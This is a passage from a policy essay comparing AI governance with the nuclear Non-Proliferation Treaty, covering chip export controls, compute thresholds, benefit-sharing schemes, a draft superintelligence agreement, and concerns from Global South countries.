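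Sastry and colleagues also accept that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect. A released trained model also has no real nuclear counterpart, because anyone with a copy can make more, which a thief can't do with a stolen bomb. But running the copies takes chips, so hardware controls can limit how widely people use a leaked model even when no one can recall it.

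AI inspectors would also have less stable thresholds than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures stay fairly stable because they depend on physics. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve, so a threshold that catches dangerous systems this year may miss equally dangerous ones a few years later.

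On the other hand, chip controls can tolerate more leakage than controls on plutonium can. A thief with a few kilograms of plutonium is most of the way to a weapon, but a few hundred smuggled chips will not train a leading model. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports that smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, and Klyman and Piliero point to Nvidia's repeated circumvention of American export controls. These reports suggest that the controls leak, but not that enough chips get through to supply a frontier laboratory.

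Klyman and Piliero reported in 2024 that the United States and China held more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. An agreement between them to control supply would therefore cover most of the hardware. Controls that one imposes on the other are less durable because, as Horowitz and Kahn note, they give the targeted country an economic reason to develop substitutes.

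Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run, appear harder to control. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were free to download, and that users could cheaply remove their safety features through further training. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if such models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the most advanced models does little to control the uses that matter.

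On this evidence, Sastry and Baker are probably right about the most advanced AI, and Horowitz and Kahn are probably right about much of the rest. Governments can probably use chips to gain lead time over the most capable systems, but not to permanently divide countries into those that have AI and those that don't. That division is what distinguishes the NPT from the rest of the nuclear system.

### Learning from a comparison that doesn't fit

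Hatz's review shows a way to use the nuclear record without assuming that AI closely resembles nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that explicitly draw on the nuclear field to make recommendations about AI, then checked their reference lists for more. The 43 works that qualified fall into four problem areas.

Some comparisons of AI with nuclear technology focus on the early years of a powerful technology. Ord (2022), for example, describes how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and concludes that AI developers can't count on a long secret lead for safety work. Others focus on international strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage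 its AI infrastructure. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, often using the IAEA as a model. The rest concern safety rules within one country, such as requiring developers to demonstrate that risks are below a set level, as nuclear operators must.

Hatz's main finding is that most of this work doesn't depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Researchers draw on nuclear history for terms to describe strategic problems, warnings about what fails, and precedents that make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. They can also learn from the differences. Researchers who saw that inspectors couldn't count software the way they count warheads focused on chips instead.

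This is persuasive within its scope, but the review is weak evidence that the analogy is sound. Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, which probably excluded some critics of the analogy. AI also needs to resemble nuclear technology much less for governments to learn from the NPT's mistakes than for them to copy its rules. A government can learn from India's exemption that suppliers may reward a country for staying outside a treaty, whatever the treaty covers. But to copy Article II, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, it would have to define what countries are giving up in AI.

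Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, worries about how the comparison influences governments. It leads some people to propose inspectors and others to propose racing. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gibbons also compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a model. The launch kills directly, while a released model does harm later, through the people who misuse it. Gibbons finds the comparison useful for showing the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. It also reveals a gap in any AI treaty closely modelled on the NPT. The NPT binds governments, but according to Klyman and Piliero, companies built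 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks, and should come first.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) raises a different objection in *Against historic normalization*. He suspects that people compare AI to the nuclear arms race because they find it reassuring, knowing that the race was managed and that the West won the Cold War. The comparison is less reassuring in countries still waiting for the disarmament talks that Article VI promised than it is in Washington.

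### Who would carry the burden

A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still build reactors and treat cancer with radiation, but because AI is so general, a country that gave up advanced AI would lose a tool for most kinds of work. A treaty couldn't easily reduce that loss by exempting peaceful uses, as Article IV of the NPT does, because the same AI systems serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

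If chip controls are easy to evade, their burden would be uneven as well as heavy. They bind buyers who obey the law and those who can neither make their own chips nor afford smuggled ones. A large country with money and engineers may evade the controls or learn to make its own chips, while a poor country that never meant to compete in AI can do neither. Such controls don't apply equally, even if their text treats every country alike.

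Because AI's value rises by degrees, a treaty's fairness would also depend on where it set its threshold. The NPT's drafters could define a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before a set date, and that definition has never needed revision. An AI threshold would need constant revision. Maas cites American export controls of the 1990s on "high-performance computers", whose thresholds assumed the technology would change far more slowly than it did. If regulators lowered a compute limit to keep up with better algorithms, it would reach universities and smaller countries, while companies that had already trained larger models would keep what they had learned. A limit on frontier capability would restrict the leaders first. Restrictions on open-weight models would cost companies that sell access to closed models little, but would take free models away from users who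 can't pay. A particular model might be dangerous enough to justify that, but only if equally capable closed models faced comparable restrictions.

Because private companies dominate AI, an AI agreement could be fairer than the NPT. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which holds each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would put the heaviest duties on the countries with the leading laboratories, above all the United States and China. Both would have to agree to it, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, note that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other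 and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of the bomb. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

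## Would the promises of shared benefits and disarmament carry over to AI?

An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would have to offer something to the countries it barred from developing advanced AI, as Articles IV and VI did for the non-nuclear-weapon states. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes such a treaty, called NPT+, which confines a technology to a few states, sets norms for how those states use it, and compensates the rest through economic development. For AI, part of the compensation could be access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on its developer's computers.

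The NPT has no rules on how the five nuclear-weapon states may use their weapons, so NPT+ would improve on it there. But NPT+ has no clear equivalent of Article VI. The leading states might agree to limit themselves, but nothing in the model obliges them to work towards giving up their advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think great powers would accept this kind of regime more readily than other international controls because it protects their lead. They wouldn't have to open their own laboratories to foreigners, since tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than monitoring what happens inside a country. Cheating would also matter less, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. Suppliers could begin without the consent of the countries affected. Most of the features that appeal to the leading powers give other countries reason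 to complain.

Such a regime would also be hard to maintain. Excluded countries would protest if they weren't compensated, companies in the leading states would want to sell to them, and great powers tend to overlook violations by their friends. Support for controls weakens as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict Western committee that had restricted exports to the communist bloc. Partial exclusion may even increase the danger, because a threatened state with little compute may neglect safety to catch up.

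Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager concede that if only some nations are trusted with the most powerful AI, "there is probably no way to avoid a stratified international system". They would soften this by guaranteeing other countries the economic benefits and perhaps their security. They also note that AI's economies of scale already leave small countries at the mercy of large ones. That is a reasonable answer to critics who compare NPT+ with a world of equal countries, but a treaty could make permanent a lead that might otherwise have been temporary.

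### A cut-off date for AI

The NPT's cut-off date shows how such a lead becomes permanent. Suppose an AI treaty recognised as "AI states" only those where an organisation had trained a model with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) by 13 May 2026. Training a model of this size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which uses records of such models from the research group Epoch AI.

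At least fourteen states would qualify: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, Switzerland, Russia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa are missing from Our World in Data's list of countries, so the treaty would shut them out. India also missed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off, and this time it would be excluded for lacking a training run that a medium-sized company could afford.

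A higher threshold would produce a much smaller club. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts more than 30 models of about that size, and attributes over half of all known large models to American developers and a quarter to Chinese ones. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, using Epoch's data to August 2026, shows the two countries with nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Most of the fourteen would therefore probably be left outside with India, so whoever set the threshold would in effect decide which countries were members.

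Membership would also be harder to prove than it was in 1967, because seismographs around the world register a nuclear explosion, while a training run leaves no comparable public trace. Epoch AI looked for very large models from lesser-known laboratories by searching for test scores as good as those of models known to be that large. A country's legal status could depend on such an estimate. Epoch AI also warns that more and more models will pass any fixed threshold, so regulators will have to raise it or cope with many models. If the cutoff date stayed fixed, raising the threshold would expel some original members.

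Other proposals sort countries by their conduct or alliances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines an "NPT for AI" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Any country could qualify by passing suitable laws, which is fairer than a cutoff date, although the United States and its allies might still carry out the largest training runs in their own project. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 was more openly unequal. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it divided the world into three groups for access to chips, with almost no restrictions on a small group of close American allies. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before companies had to comply.

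### What the leaders could share

Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), compare two ways of sharing AI with poorer countries. The first follows the international funds that help countries buy vaccines and medicines, and lets recipients design their own programmes. The second, conditional access, follows Article IV of the treaty. A country would receive models, compute or money if it met safety standards and avoided certain kinds of development and use. They expect something in between, with looser conditions than nuclear safeguards because AI's connection to a catastrophic weapon is less direct.

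*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes a club of the United States and its democratic allies. The members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use their position in the chip supply chain to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Since the members would accept duties themselves, the plan is fairer than export controls alone. But the members alone would decide which systems were safe and how much to share.

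Both schemes depend a good deal on whether a country can have the benefits of AI without the dangerous capability. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager describe an American drug company whose researchers used an AI system to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. If customers reach such a system through an API, its owner can watch for requests like this and refuse them. The customer gets much of the benefit without having the model, as a country can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant.

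The customer also depends on the owner, who can raise the price or cut off access in a trade dispute. The IAEA keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium for members that cannot obtain fuel elsewhere. An international body could hold computing capacity and licensed models for the same purpose, though the leaders in AI would have to agree to supply them.

Open-weight models would give countries more independence. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), based on a workshop with experts from rich and poor countries, urged the governments meeting in India in 2026 to commit to such models and to training data that reflect more of the world's cultures. It also suggested patent pools and cheaper licences for poorer countries, like those drug companies have granted for some medicines. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model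 after its release, so recipients might prefer one, but developers might refuse to release their most capable models for the same reason. A compromise might combine open models for ordinary uses with guaranteed API access to the few that are too dangerous to release, but it would be fair only if someone other than the owners could check which models were too dangerous.

Competition between suppliers can also undermine conditions on access. Klein and Patrick argue that nuclear buyers accepted strict terms because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit proliferation, which left buyers no alternative supplier. They overstate this a little. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology despite American objections, and suppliers took years to agree on common guidelines. But the two superpowers did cooperate on non-proliferation, and it is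 doubtful that the United States and China would do the same for AI. Klein and Patrick warn that if Western governments attach strict conditions, countries may turn to China, which has long offered infrastructure loans without demands about human rights or good governance.

The risk has grown since 2024, because Chinese companies now release many of the most capable open-weight models, and a country can download those without accepting any safety inspection. The United States has more leverage over hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that it had about 75% of the computing power in a global dataset of AI supercomputers, compared with 15% for China. So conditions attached to advanced chips might hold for some years, while conditions attached to all but the best models probably won't. This competition also helps recipients, because a government with two possible suppliers can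 bargain, which few countries could do when they wanted a reactor in 1970. But this bargaining power may come at the expense of safety.

Governments can promise money more easily than technology, but the sums so far are small. Klein and Patrick mention a British-led programme of $100 million for AI in Africa. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. If the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77 shared it equally, each would receive a little over $20 million. Epoch puts the cost of training one of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions. The fund would still be more concrete than Article IV, but governments would contribute voluntarily, as they do to the IAEA's technical cooperation.

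### What the leaders could give up

An AI version of Article VI could take three main forms. The leading states could cap the power of their own systems, open them to inspection, or put them under shared control.

OpenAI's 2023 plan relies on inspecting the leading AI developers, whereas NPT safeguards fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager doubt that great powers would allow this, since they have never accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. They are even warier when software is involved, because a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows how it works, while shells remain just as useful after an inspector counts them. Inspection alone also wouldn't narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else, since a laboratory could pass every audit and keep its lead.

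A cap comes closer to what Article VI was meant to achieve, because it would limit the leaders' advantage. Governments would still need inspectors to check that nobody exceeded it, so a cap would face the political difficulties of inspection.

Shared control would go furthest. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call it an International Monopoly, in which a single organisation runs the most advanced AI. The failed Baruch Plan of 1946 had a similar aim for atomic energy. Such a monopoly might need less intrusive monitoring than rival national programmes under a cap, though governments would lose some sovereignty. Its fairness would depend on who controlled the organisation. If only the United States and its allies had votes, most countries would be no better off than under NPT+.

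Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They explain the apparent exceptions. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 when they already had nuclear weapons, which British analysts considered a far better deterrent, and the Soviet Union broke the ban anyway. The Outer Space Treaty forbade placing nuclear weapons in orbit when few strategists thought them useful there. The 1972 limit on missile defences covered systems that would not have changed the strategic balance.

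This is strong evidence against relying on the leaders' goodwill, but it is less conclusive than it looks, because after a government gives up a weapon, a historian can nearly always find a substitute for it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is harder to explain this way. It made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships and limited the size of new ones, at a time when navies still measured their strength in battleships. It was also openly unequal, allowing Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan resented the ratio and left in 1936. The episode suggests that great powers can limit an important weapon for a time, and that unequal limits give the disadvantaged party a reason to leave.

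### The draft agreement against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the leaders could accept a cap because superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. A government has no reason to keep a weapon that would also kill its own people, whether or not a substitute exists. This argument works only if governments believe in the danger, and the paper concedes that the political will does not yet exist. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the risk of human extinction from AI. Their text has the same preamble as the campaigners' draft treaty, but much more detailed explanatory notes.

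The limits on training would be the same for every party. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a little below the scale of several leading models of 2025, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility open to inspectors. American and Chinese companies would have to stop the work in which they lead. The NPT requires far less of the five nuclear-weapon states. Scher and colleagues count giving up the American lead among the plan's drawbacks.

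Power over the agreement is much less equal. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, though they could admit others, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. Training runs that needed approval would have to get it in writing from both an American and a Chinese inspector, wherever they took place. A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, and the draft doesn't require a member to stand aside when the inspection would be on its own territory, so either power could apparently block an inspection of itself. The council could also amend the agreement without any other party's consent, whereas an amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all the parties.

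Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's board, which oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members, most of them without nuclear weapons. They justify the smaller council by arguing that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a small group can act quickly. Those are good reasons to give the two countries seats, but weaker reasons to let them rewrite everyone else's obligations.

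The draft also in effect sets a cut-off date. Companies could keep running models they had trained above the limit before the agreement took effect, but nobody could train new ones of that size without special permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. Latecomers could use the ones with open weights, but the owners of the others would not have to share them. The preamble refers to preserving access to AI's benefits, and parties could normally buy chips from one another, but the draft includes no fund for poorer countries and no duty to help them.

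Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips from members, and members could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop them from building superintelligence. A country that left would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, whereas the NPT does not require a departing state to hand over its reactors. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the agreement's proponents believe, strict rules on leaving are hard to avoid, but they make it more important that the countries bound by them have a vote.

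### What writers and governments in the Global South want

Much of the writing from developing countries is less concerned with superintelligence than with dependence on foreign companies. Vijayakumar (2024), in *AI Ethics for the Global South*, a paper for an Indian research institute, identifies four concerns:

- extractivism, or the taking of data, minerals and cheap labour from poorer countries to build AI for richer ones;
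- exclusion, as AI destroys outsourced jobs and widens the gap between countries;
- ethnocentrism, when AI systems and ethical codes reflect only Western values;
- enforcement, because voluntary codes give poorer countries little means of holding technology companies to account.

The last of these is a request for more control over AI. Vijayakumar wants India to build support for a binding agreement on standards for safe and responsible AI, provided that it leaves developing countries room to innovate. Vijayakumar also warns that a strategic breakthrough in richer countries could lead them to set up "technology denial regimes", a term some scholars in the Global South use for the Nuclear Suppliers Group and similar export-control clubs. The two positions are consistent because Vijayakumar supports rules on how companies build and use AI, but objects to rules that deny it to some countries.

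The paper's view of the nuclear past is distinctively Indian, citing India's "impeccable" record on non-proliferation as a reason for India to speak for the Global South. That description is defensible if it means India has not passed nuclear weapons to others, but India built its own outside the treaty. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa, which joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, might not choose India to represent them on this point. Developing countries also differ in what they want from AI policy. According to Vijayakumar's survey of national strategies, Thailand calls for monitoring throughout an AI system's life and considers the threat from autonomous weapons, Brazil stresses supervisory bodies to prevent misuse of facial recognition, and Chile and Argentina emphasise protection for workers.

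In February 2026 India hosted the first of the international AI summits held in the Global South. Narayanan and Danish (2026), in a brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, praise it for focusing on those countries' priorities. They complain that earlier rule-making was spread across too many forums and often neglected those priorities. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's New Delhi Declaration, which calls for wider access to AI resources and supports open-source AI. It also includes a section on secure and trusted AI, so its signatories did not reject safety measures. However, it stresses national sovereignty and creates no inspectorate.

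The companies at the summit voluntarily committed to study how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Neither commitment would limit what they build. The South Centre brief describes the United Nations, where every country has a vote, as more promising. That month the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the forty members of a new scientific panel on AI. The panel can assess AI's risks and benefits for all countries, but it cannot make a company share a model or stop training one.
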